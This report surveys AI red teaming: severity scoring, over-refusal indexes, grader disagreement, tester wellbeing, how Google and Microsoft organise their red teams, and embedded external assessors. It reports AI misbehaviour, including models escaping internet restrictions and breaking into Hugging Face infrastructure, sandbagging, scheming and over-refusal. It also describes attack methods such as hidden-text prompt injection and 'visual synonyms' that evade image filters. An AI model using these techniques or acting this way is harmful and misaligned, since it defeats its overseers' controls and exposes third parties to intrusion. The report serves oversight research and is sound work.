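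The two scores together determine the severity, which runs from P0 (critical) through P1 (high) to P2 (medium). If a model writes a working scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders also add up partial answers across a conversation, since attackers may split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They score a request the same way even if the user claims to be a professional security tester.

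In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model had a violation rate below 16%, and the two best had rates below 1%.

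These percentages come from a simpler procedure than the one Scale recommends. Each prompt was a single message, so the test could not catch a task split across several turns. An AI judge counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on, so the 44% is not a rate of critical findings. Scale also has a commercial interest in showing that models need such testing. Even so, the gap between 44% and under 1% is probably too large for errors by the judge to explain.

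Oathout and colleagues argue that a frontier model that refuses to explain a port scanner "protects no one", because the developer loses help and the attacker switches to a more permissive model. This is convincing for port scanners, which are well documented, but much less so for an attack that only the strongest closed models could help with, since the attacker would have no other model to switch to.

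### Counting wrongful refusals

A model that refused everything would have scored 0% on Scale's 1,849 prompts but been useless, so testers also need to send harmless requests. Scale writes prompts on each topic in four ways and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers. The index gives refusals more weight because it covers severe harms.

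Good examples of harmless requests are hard to invent in cybersecurity. Defenders scan networks for weaknesses and take apart attackers' tools, so their requests can look exactly like an attacker's. Scale Labs used 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition to measure how often models refuse legitimate defensive work. The competition authorises the students' work, so a refusal there is much easier to classify as a mistake than one in an invented scenario.

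Artificial Analysis left out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, and areas that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it also means the index excludes many of the harms that ordinary users are likely to encounter. For example, a model could score very well even if it always drew secretaries as women.

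### Why graders disagree

Ganguli and colleagues measured how far people agreed on whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attacker's success on the same scale of 0 to 4 that the attackers had used. The researchers then calculated Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate of agreement, and P_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for the attackers and reviewers together was only 0.32. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, kappa rose to 0.49, so part of the disagreement was about degree. Leaving out the attackers' ratings of their own work raised it to 0.55, which is still not very high.

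Some outputs are hard to classify under any rule. A model may refuse and then give the answer, or respond to a request for bomb-making instructions with steps that would never work. Several people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had struggled with such cases, and one said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem". Scale's second score deals with the useless bomb instructions, because they bring the user no closer to a bomb. Hate speech has no equivalent test, because it can do harm without anyone using it.

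Better rules can reduce disagreement between raters. Google's early human ratings were inconsistent because the company lacked standard definitions of safety, and Meier-Hellstern reports that guidelines based on its policies made raters more accurate. But Google's researchers also found patterns of disagreement between demographic groups, and published a dataset called DICES that records them. An average rating can hide that one group consistently finds a reply offensive while another sees nothing wrong. Both groups can learn from guidelines what the company forbids, but someone at the company still has to decide whose reaction the policy should follow.

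Definitions that help graders may make attackers less effective, if the lower success rates in the 22,500 simulated attacks also apply to people. A red team could give its graders detailed definitions and its attackers looser instructions with examples. The graders would then sometimes receive findings that fit none of their categories, which is useful.

### Experts, languages and cultures

Some content is too specialised for crowdworkers or AI judges to grade reliably. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges good enough for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Microsoft brought in subject experts for several operations in these fields. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for drug recipes, and the researchers could not tell whether the workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers.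 A layperson might mark a convincing but wrong answer as dangerous, or miss a correct step that would worry a chemist.

Experts can also help decide what to test. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that US government specialists informed the scope and question types of DualChem, a benchmark on chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses. Such collaboration seems uncommon among researchers. None of the 22 people in the interview study had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the finding may not apply to company teams. It still matters because other testers reuse the prompt sets that such researchers publish.

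Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training in English only, then tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages have plenty of text to learn from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that less common ones need further study.

Other testers have had less encouraging results. One tester interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. In English, the model sarcastically replied that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A tester working in only one language would have missed one of these failures. Another interviewee found that a model could be safe in each language separately but fail when a sentence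 mixed several.

Testers still have to decide what counts as harm after the probes are translated. One researcher could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Two others were unsure whether a model had broken copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. A team that wrote its probes in the US and translated them into Korean would mostly be testing for harms as Americans see them, and would need Korean testers to suggest what was missing.

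### The psychological cost to testers

Red teamers help create the harmful material they review, whereas content moderators review material that other people have made. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* describes the job as taking on the persona of someone such as a sex trafficker or a terrorist, inventing a plan for that person and then judging the output. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this can cause moral injury, which is guilt and shame from taking part in something that violates one's own moral beliefs. They cite earlier research in which red teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work.

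Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to show that people can be distressed even when they know nobody real is on the other side. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner and showed signs of stress, although they knew the learner did not exist. The stress was weaker when the learner communicated only by text, which is how most red teamers interact with a model. The experiment makes short-term distress among red teamers plausible but provides little evidence about lasting damage.

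*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that psychological research on red teamers is limited, including on how the risk varies with the severity of the content. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) used clinical interviews to study the mental health of content moderators, and suggests that red teamers could develop similar problems if employers do not plan for them.

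Ganguli and colleagues found little distress among the people who reviewed their attack transcripts. On a scale from 0 to 4, the reviewers gave an average of 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed, and some wrote that the work was fun. But the survey was optional and drew only 49 responses from 15 people, who were reading attacks that others had written and could skip any conversation after seeing a preview. The result shows that the work need not be distressing under good conditions, but it is limited evidence of how spending months playing a trafficker would affect someone.

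In addition to the previews, Anthropic tried to protect workers in that study by warning them about the content, letting attackers choose topics they could tolerate, and setting up a chat channel where reviewers could talk to each other and to the researchers. Professionals who had dealt with harmful content at other companies advised paying by time rather than by quota, because quotas add stress. Anthropic paid the reviewers by time but paid most of the attackers by the set, which also encouraged the template insults.

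Other employers have made similar commitments. Microsoft wants its testers to have mental health support and to be able to stop when they need to. OpenAI's account of its work with outside testers calls for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

Pendse and colleagues suggest further measures from other professions. Actors use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character, and a red teamer could similarly keep a separate computer profile for attacks. Teams could hold debriefings about how an attack felt as well as how it worked. Managers could vary assignments so that nobody spends every week on the same kind of abuse, and hire support staff who know the job, including former red teamers. These ideas are sensible and mostly cheap, but their track record is with actors, therapists and photographers, so employers would have to find out how well they work for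 red teamers.

Many red teamers are contractors who may not have health benefits, and confidentiality agreements discourage them from discussing their work. Pendse and colleagues point out that these agreements usually cover the flaws testers find and may not cover how testers feel. Red teamers at different companies might therefore be able to support each other without revealing secrets.

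## How developers organise their internal red teams

Security testing and content testing need different skills and produce different kinds of evidence, so a developer has to decide whether one team should do both.

| | Security-focused testing | Content-focused testing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting question | What could an attacker steal, change or take over? | What could the system produce that breaks the owner's rules or hurts someone? |
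| Actor | A criminal, spy, activist or disloyal employee | A hostile user or an ordinary one |
| Proof of success | Test data leaves the system, or the system takes a forbidden action | One output breaks a written rule, or many outputs show a harmful pattern |
| Reproducibility | Usually good for ordinary software flaws, less so for attacks on a model | Often uncertain, so testers repeat the prompt and count failures |
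| Who can judge | Security engineers, often from logs | Trained raters, plus specialists in fields such as medicine or chemistry |
| Who repairs | Engineers who control permissions, servers and interfaces | Staff who train the model, write its standing instructions and run its filters |

This division is often less clear in real products. Fabian and Crisp note that exercises by Google's AI Red Team can find security, privacy or abuse problems, depending on where the company has deployed the AI.

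### One weakness, two findings

In the mail assistant example from Microsoft's five-part scheme, the model confuses instructions with data, so a security tester might get it to display a link that installs malware. A content tester could use the same weakness to put a racist insult or dangerous medical advice into the assistant's summary. The user would then read abusive or dangerous text from a tool their employer told them to trust, even though nothing had been stolen.

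Some attacks are hard to classify as either a security problem or a content problem. Fabian and Crisp imagine a mail service that asks a language model whether each message is phishing. A scammer uses text hidden from the recipient to instruct the model to label the message legitimate. The scammer has defeated a security control, but the model's only error is a wrong label.

The obvious repairs also differ. Blocking outside links would stop the malware but not the insult, and a filter for abusive language would miss a malicious link in a polite summary. If two teams report these problems separately, the product team may patch each one without fixing the weakness behind both. Microsoft's scheme makes the shared weakness easier to spot, because the two reports would have the same entry under "weakness" and different entries under "impact", but someone still has to compare them.

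### Google's separate teams

Google has separate teams for security testing and content testing. Its AI Red Team simulates attackers. According to Fabian and Crisp, the team measures how much damage an attack could do, looks for ways around new AI defences, and gives the company's defenders practice at detecting and responding to attacks. It also explains the risks to product developers and argues for spending on security.

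Google's Content Adversarial Red Team looks for harmful output. Google reported in February 2025 that the team had conducted more than 150 exercises across various products, and a year later that it had conducted more than 350 in 2025 alone. The team had apparently run about twice as many exercises in one year as in its whole previous history, but neither report defines an exercise, so some of the growth could come from smaller ones. The team's specialists cover areas such as child safety and test text, audio, images, video and agents. People lead the work, and automated attacks extend it to more cases.

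Google formed a third group, the Novel AI Testing team, for systems such as advanced agents and Personal Intelligence, an opt-in feature that lets Gemini use data from a person's other Google services. Personalised systems are hard to test because the same answer can be harmless to one user and hurtful to another. For example, a cheerful reminder about a baby's due date would distress someone who had recently miscarried. The team therefore built evaluations that account for the user's context. Since it runs these at scale, some of its work is probably closer to benchmarking than to red teaming.

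Agents create another difficulty, because a test on the live internet could harm real websites or people. Google built a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates online services and the attacks an agent might meet there. In February 2026 it was also adding monitoring programs called "Buddy Agents", which log what the tested agent does and check whether it follows the rules.

The AI Red Team works alongside Google's traditional security red team, which is more than a decade old. A 2023 talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, *AI red teaming tradecraft*, set out which team should test what:

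- For an interface through which other software calls a model, the traditional red team may be enough.
- During model development, the traditional team attacks the infrastructure and the supply chain, which includes outside code and data. The AI team helps researchers anticipate new threats, and testers probe the model itself.
- For a product with a model built into it, Google needs both red teams as well as narrower tests of the model.

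The traditional team can handle more of the work on a bare interface because, as Fabian and Rosenblatt explain, a model on its own is rarely an attractive target unless the attacker wants to steal its weights.

Google's AI Red Team uses findings from content red teaming by the company's Trust and Safety staff when it plans its scenarios. It also shares ideas and skills with the traditional red team, and Google adds new attacks on AI to the standard methods its testers use when they imitate a known type of attacker. Fabian and Rosenblatt say the teams work together because real attackers don't care about boundaries between departments.

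The traditional team also increasingly needs to understand AI, even when it attacks a system that contains none. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security*, argues that the biggest blind spot for defenders is an attacker who uses agents. He wants security red teams to build their own attacking agent. They could start by automating one part of a manual exercise, such as mapping a network, and add another part with each exercise until a coordinating program could run a whole attack. The company would then learn whether it can tell an attacker's agent from an employee's, and whether its defences wait for human approval when there is no time for it. If other companies follow this advice, AI expertise will be less concentrated in separate AI teams.

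### Microsoft's joint team

Microsoft's AI Red Team does both security and content testing. It grew out of the company's existing red teams and became official in 2018. Bullwinkel and colleagues count more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, covering more than 100 products.

In 2021 the team mostly tested the security of applications. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, the team devoted a growing share of its operations to looking for harmful content. It also kept testing for security problems such as stolen data, leaked passwords and ways for an outsider to run code on a company machine.

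The number of operations has also risen quickly. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the team carried out 67 operations in 2024, so 2024 probably accounts for most of the roughly 80 that Bullwinkel and colleagues counted. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 operations for 2025, about 1.5 times the 2024 figure.

Even at that pace, the red team can examine only a small part of what Microsoft releases. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. If each of 100 operations had covered two of these, the team would have examined about 8% of them. The two periods overlap by only six months, however, and many of the features may have been minor. Microsoft reserves the team for new or high-impact technology and risks.

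Microsoft's product teams assess their own work against a company standard, while a separate central programme measures risks systematically, using benchmarks and automated evaluations. For most releases, then, the people looking for faults probably include those who built the product. To help them do this better, Microsoft ran workshops on threat modelling for agents, which more than 3,000 engineers attended. The workshops covered problems such as an agent misusing its tools or gaining permissions it should not have.

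The red team works with the Office of Responsible AI, which helps define the categories of harmful content. The company also has a common severity scale for security flaws and content problems, the AI Security & Safety Bug Bar. This is particularly useful to a joint team, which might otherwise have no way to rank a leaked password against a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

Microsoft's red team finds risks, and product teams fix them. This lets the testers move on to the next product, leaves the repair to people who know the code, and keeps the testers from judging their own repairs. But when the testers find a serious fault, its repair depends on another team's schedule. This is harder when one weakness needs several mitigations, as in the mail assistant, where one group might control the model and another the links on the page.

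Brunner and colleagues recommend deciding, before an exercise starts, who will fix the problems it finds. This is good advice for any red team, since problems that nobody is assigned to fix are easy to ignore.

### One team or several

A joint team has an advantage with attacks that cross the boundary between content and security. The automated voice scam that Microsoft's testers built began with a failure of safety training but could end in theft. A company with separate teams would have to decide which one should test for this, and each might reasonably assume the other was doing it.

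A joint team can also reuse its methods more easily. If one tester finds a jailbreak that another could use for a different purpose, they may already be working on the same project, whereas separate teams need a deliberate way to share it.

The main argument for separate teams is expertise. Few people know both how to break into a network and how adults groom children online. A specialist team can recruit for one of these skills and give its staff managers who understand the work. Separation also makes it easier to limit who sees disturbing material, since an engineer testing file permissions does not need to read abusive conversations.

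Separate teams also keep security testing and content testing from competing for the same testers' hours. In a joint team, a public scandal about a chatbot's remarks could easily draw testers away from less visible security work. Content testing has grown as a share of Microsoft's operations, but this doesn't show that testers were drawn away from security, because the total number of operations rose so fast that security testing could have grown while its share fell.

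The published counts do not show which arrangement works better. Google's 350 exercises covered only content, while Microsoft's 100 operations covered both content and security, and one operation could include several products. Both numbers measure how much testing each company did, and a team that ran 50 long exercises might find more serious faults than one that ran 300 short ones.

A small developer is probably better off with a joint team, because two teams of three people would each lack important skills. Separate teams can work at a large company if they share a record of weaknesses and someone is responsible for planning attacks that combine their methods. Google already does some of this, so its arrangement differs from Microsoft's less than the team names suggest.

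Neither arrangement gives a company all the expertise it needs. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* acknowledges that no single internal team can replicate the necessary specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge, so the company is building an outside network.

### What employees know and what they stand to lose

Internal red teams can see a product long before outsiders can. They may have access to design documents, source code and unfinished models, and they can ask the engineer who wrote a component how it works. Brunner and colleagues advise red teams to join research projects early. A fault usually costs much less to correct in a design than in a product with millions of users.

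Employees can also retest a product after an outside consultant's contract would have ended. Fabian and Crisp recommend trying newly developed attacks on systems the team tested earlier, because the new methods may expose old weaknesses.

But employees may share the builders' assumptions about how people will use the product. Military organisations have faced a similar problem. Majumdar and colleagues describe how Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and then set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* to challenge prevailing views. The US Department of Defense created formal red team units after the attacks of September 11, 2001, partly to prevent groupthink. Members of these units still worked for the institutions they criticised, but disagreement was part of their job. A corporate red team needs similar protection, especially when it questions a product that senior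 managers have already promised to customers.

Conflict of interest is the harder problem. The developer pays the testers, decides which products they attack and controls what they may publish. A serious finding may delay a launch that colleagues' bonuses depend on. These pressures can affect results even if no one suppresses a report. For example, a product manager can argue that an attack is unrealistic, and a tester who has to keep working with that manager may agree to a lower severity rating.

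Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the council that oversees the company's responsible AI programme. Its members are senior executives from across the business, including engineering and sales. They have the authority to act on a warning, but many of them also have products to sell, which makes it hard to separate oversight from commercial interests. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which could give a red teamer another route if managers dismiss a finding.

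Testers can also have an incentive to exaggerate. Google's AI Red Team is supposed to argue for security spending, and Brunner and colleagues describe red teamers as "storytellers" who relate security risks to business impact. This role is legitimate, since a team that cannot order repairs has to persuade people to make them, but it gives the team a reason to prefer a dramatic attack to a dull one that would affect more users.

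Developers could make their internal red teaming easier to judge by publishing more than the number of exercises. For example, they could report how many critical flaws a red team found before a launch and how many remained unresolved on launch day. These figures would reveal little to an attacker. A low count could mean either a safe product or a weak team, but readers would at least learn whether the company acted on the flaws it knew about.

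### The charge that red teams fixate on models

In a critique published in July 2025, Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect the larger system of software, people and institutions. They propose red teaming at two levels, a micro level for the model and a macro level for the whole life of the system.

Their macro-level examples include several failures that no prompt would expose. A monitoring system may produce so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention and miss a real incident. A model's performance may decline as the world changes. When a company replaces an old system, its staff may keep relying on abilities that the new one lacks.

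The critique argues from existing literature and does not survey how companies spend their testing time. Majumdar and colleagues cite Microsoft's own paper for the narrower claim that many approaches neglect how vulnerabilities appear in real products. The review that Sinha and colleagues cite gives the critique some further support, but it covers published research, and company practice may differ.

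About three-quarters of the products Microsoft's red team had tested were larger than a model, according to SC Media's breakdown: 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. The examples of the outdated video component and the three-step theft of user data both came from operations that looked beyond the model.

This answers only part of the critique, because Microsoft and its critics define "system" differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly mean the model and the technology connected to it, while Majumdar and colleagues also include the people who use it, the organisation that runs it and its effects on society. For example, even if a mail assistant resists every attack and writes accurate summaries, employees might stop reading the original messages, and after a year they might be worse at noticing when a customer is angry. A red team that spent three weeks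 attacking the assistant could not observe this.

Somebody should study such effects, but it isn't obvious that red teams should do it. Watching how employees' habits change over a year takes different skills from attacking a product before launch. Majumdar and colleagues themselves want red teaming paired with a wider programme of testing and evaluation. They acknowledge that their proposals would be difficult to coordinate and that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to AI.

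Their call for mixed teams is easier to put into practice. They want technical staff to look for flaws in the model, policy experts to look for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the relevant field to assess what could happen when the model is used. They cite research suggesting that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics. A developer could add some of this expertise to an exercise without reorganising the whole company, as Microsoft did when it consulted psychologists and doctors about conversations with distressed users.

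Majumdar and colleagues also warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if nobody turns the findings into improvements. They want companies to track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused another. This is especially important at Microsoft, where the people who find a fault have to hand it to others. The company is developing internal tools that combine the results of attacks, measurements and real incidents, so that product teams and senior managers can follow them. Majumdar and colleagues do not expect a company to fix every risk its red team identifies, but they want it to know which risks it is accepting before it releases the product.

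## Outside experts and assessors invited by the developer

Inviting outsiders can help with two weaknesses of internal red teams: gaps in expertise and conflicts of interest. A chemist can add knowledge by answering the developer's questions, even if the developer controls everything else. But an assessor whose job is to reassure the public has to be free to choose the tests and publish bad results.

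### How OpenAI plans a campaign

OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company plans a campaign, meaning a defined effort to test one system or one area of risk.

Staff start planning by asking what they don't yet know about the model and who might misuse it, then recruit people who can find out. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and bias. Employees usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results. The recruits can then widen the list, which matters because a company that doesn't expect people to ask its model for legal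 advice may not think of recruiting a lawyer.

Next, staff choose which version of the model or system the testers will attack and which interface they will use. A programming interface lets testers send large numbers of prompts automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what a customer would see. A purpose-built platform can display several answers to the same prompt side by side.

Testers' instructions depend on the goal. Those looking for new kinds of risk often get open-ended instructions. In a more structured campaign, OpenAI may specify the subject, the threat model and the form of the report. Testers usually record the prompt, the reply, the type of harm, a risk level and their reasons for it.

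After the campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they may have to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. They can then turn the testers' prompts into an automated evaluation. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote many more prompts based on the testers' prompts. A GPT-4-based classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused or rewritten the forbidden ones. This is much cheaper than repeating the campaign for every new version. But GPT-4 both wrote the extra prompts and checked the results, so a gap in its understanding of a harm could have affected both.

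Developers turn some findings into evaluations that cover more than the original prompt. Testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64. OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could read.

### Four levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues describe four versions that testers might receive, which differ mainly in how many mitigations they include. Mitigations are changes to the model or system that should stop a failure or limit its harm.

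| Version | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without mitigations | Early signs of what the model can do before anyone restricts it | How safe the product will be, or everything the finished model will be able to do |
| Unreleased model with some mitigations | Whether the model's own refusals work, and which abilities later training has added | How safe the product will be |
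| Unreleased model with model and system mitigations | Whether filters and other protections around the model work | How well the company will detect and stop abuse in the live product |
| Released product | How the whole system behaves, including its tools, monitoring and enforcement of rules | Flaws in time to protect the first users |

None of these versions is both early and complete, so a developer that wants a full picture has to test at several stages. Testers may also underestimate a raw model because it is awkward to use. OpenAI has since given some biology and cybersecurity assessors "helpful-only" models, which are trained to be useful but answer any request, even a harmful one. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), these assessors tested models with and without safety mitigations. Comparing the results shows how much of the protection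 comes from the mitigations and how much from the model's lack of ability.

Red teamers working on DALL-E found that "visual synonyms" could get past its defences against sexually explicit images. These are innocent-sounding descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it released the system. Testers who had only a version without filters could not have found this weakness.

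Testers also found that GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, in some cases imitated the user's own voice without being asked. Criminals might want this ability for fraud or impersonation. OpenAI built mitigations to keep the assistant to its preset voices and an evaluation that detects when it departs from them. It also used recordings the testers had supplied in many accents to check whether the model performed equally well for different speakers.

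Inviting outsiders before release has drawbacks. A tester may learn about a new jailbreak that criminals don't yet know. Many testers also do research or run businesses of their own, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives them an unfair advantage over competitors. As models become more expert, fewer people are qualified to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

### Working to a brief or choosing the method

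The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes outsiders who extend a developer's own capacity from those who test its safety claims by different methods. A company short of virologists might hire some to run its existing tests. This gives the company better results from those tests, but if the tests measure the wrong things, the virologists may never get the chance to say so. External assessors instead choose their methods and form their own judgement.

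OpenAI uses outsiders in both ways. In what it calls subject-matter expert probing, biologists tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI chose the question and collected their answers in surveys. It does not count this as red teaming, because the experts were measuring what the model could do, not attacking a particular safeguard.

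Outside organisations used their own methods to test GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking, deception and working alone for long periods. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This helped them look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it detects that it is being tested.

OpenAI used a third arrangement for its open-weight model gpt-oss. It wanted to know whether someone could retrain the model to help with biological or computer attacks. The experiment needed equipment and skills that few outside organisations have, so OpenAI ran it and asked assessors to criticise the method and results. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others. This was a sensible compromise, although the assessors still relied on evidence that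 OpenAI had produced.

Microsoft launched its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. One part is a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can join Microsoft's red teaming when its employees lack the knowledge needed. The other part is a set of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Microsoft says it attached no conditions to the gifts because it does not want to steer the research toward its products. Some of the labs study how attackers could manipulate AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders.

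The gifts let the labs choose their own questions, but a gift alone does not provide access to an unreleased Microsoft product. The network gives specialists a direct role in testing, though those who join a Microsoft exercise may have little say over its scope. The alliance should help most with the language and cultural gaps that content testers run into. It is less suited to checking whether Microsoft has been honest about a particular product.

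Google DeepMind also uses outside evaluators, but its safety framework commits it to external evaluations only "as appropriate". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the same phrase and that OpenAI promises such work "when available and feasible". With wording like this, a company could skip outside testing of a model without clearly breaking its promise. Reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised Google DeepMind to invest more in third-party testing for dangerous capabilities and to be more open about it.

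### From short visits to embedded assessors

Until recently, assessors often received only the final version of a model, shortly before public release, though OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model had early versions as well as the launch candidates. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by sending prompts to a model.

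An incident in 2026 supports this argument. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No test of the finished product could have prevented the break-in, which happened during development.

An embedded assessor is an external assessor with continuing access inside the developer, similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues trace the idea's use in AI to two visits by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red teaming some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look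 directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These visits were useful but too short to count as continuing access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access."

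OpenAI published principles for such work the same month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages an activity's risks. Assessors would check the evidence and whether staff had followed the conditions. They would also attack the safeguards with partial knowledge of how these work, known as grey box access. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

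Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

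In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect bad behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run.

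The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but work done mainly to help OpenAI's researchers gives outsiders less of a check on the company.

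Three of these arrangements have terms detailed enough to compare. The METR column describes an assessment METR carried out at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
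| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Developer's control of the report | Can redact any non-public information | Can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the limits affected its conclusions |

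Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms, under which Transluce receives no fee and OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. In its 2025 account of outside testing, OpenAI said that it offered all its assessors compensation, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the result. An assessor who depends on the fee might still avoid offending the developer that pays it.

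### How independent are they?

The first problem is limited access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and OpenAI also had to approve the staff Transluce sends. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could easily discourage an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

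OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to talk to people not on the list.

Developers do have reasons for caution. An assessor working in the developer's office may see trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, and could be a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and repeatedly probed its systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest handling such risks by vetting assessors, supervising them and limiting what they can take away. They would also require developers to give a specific reason each time they refuse access, which would make it harder to use security as an excuse.

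A six-week pilot may be long enough to review a set of tests, but a company can change its models and monitoring soon after the assessors leave. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

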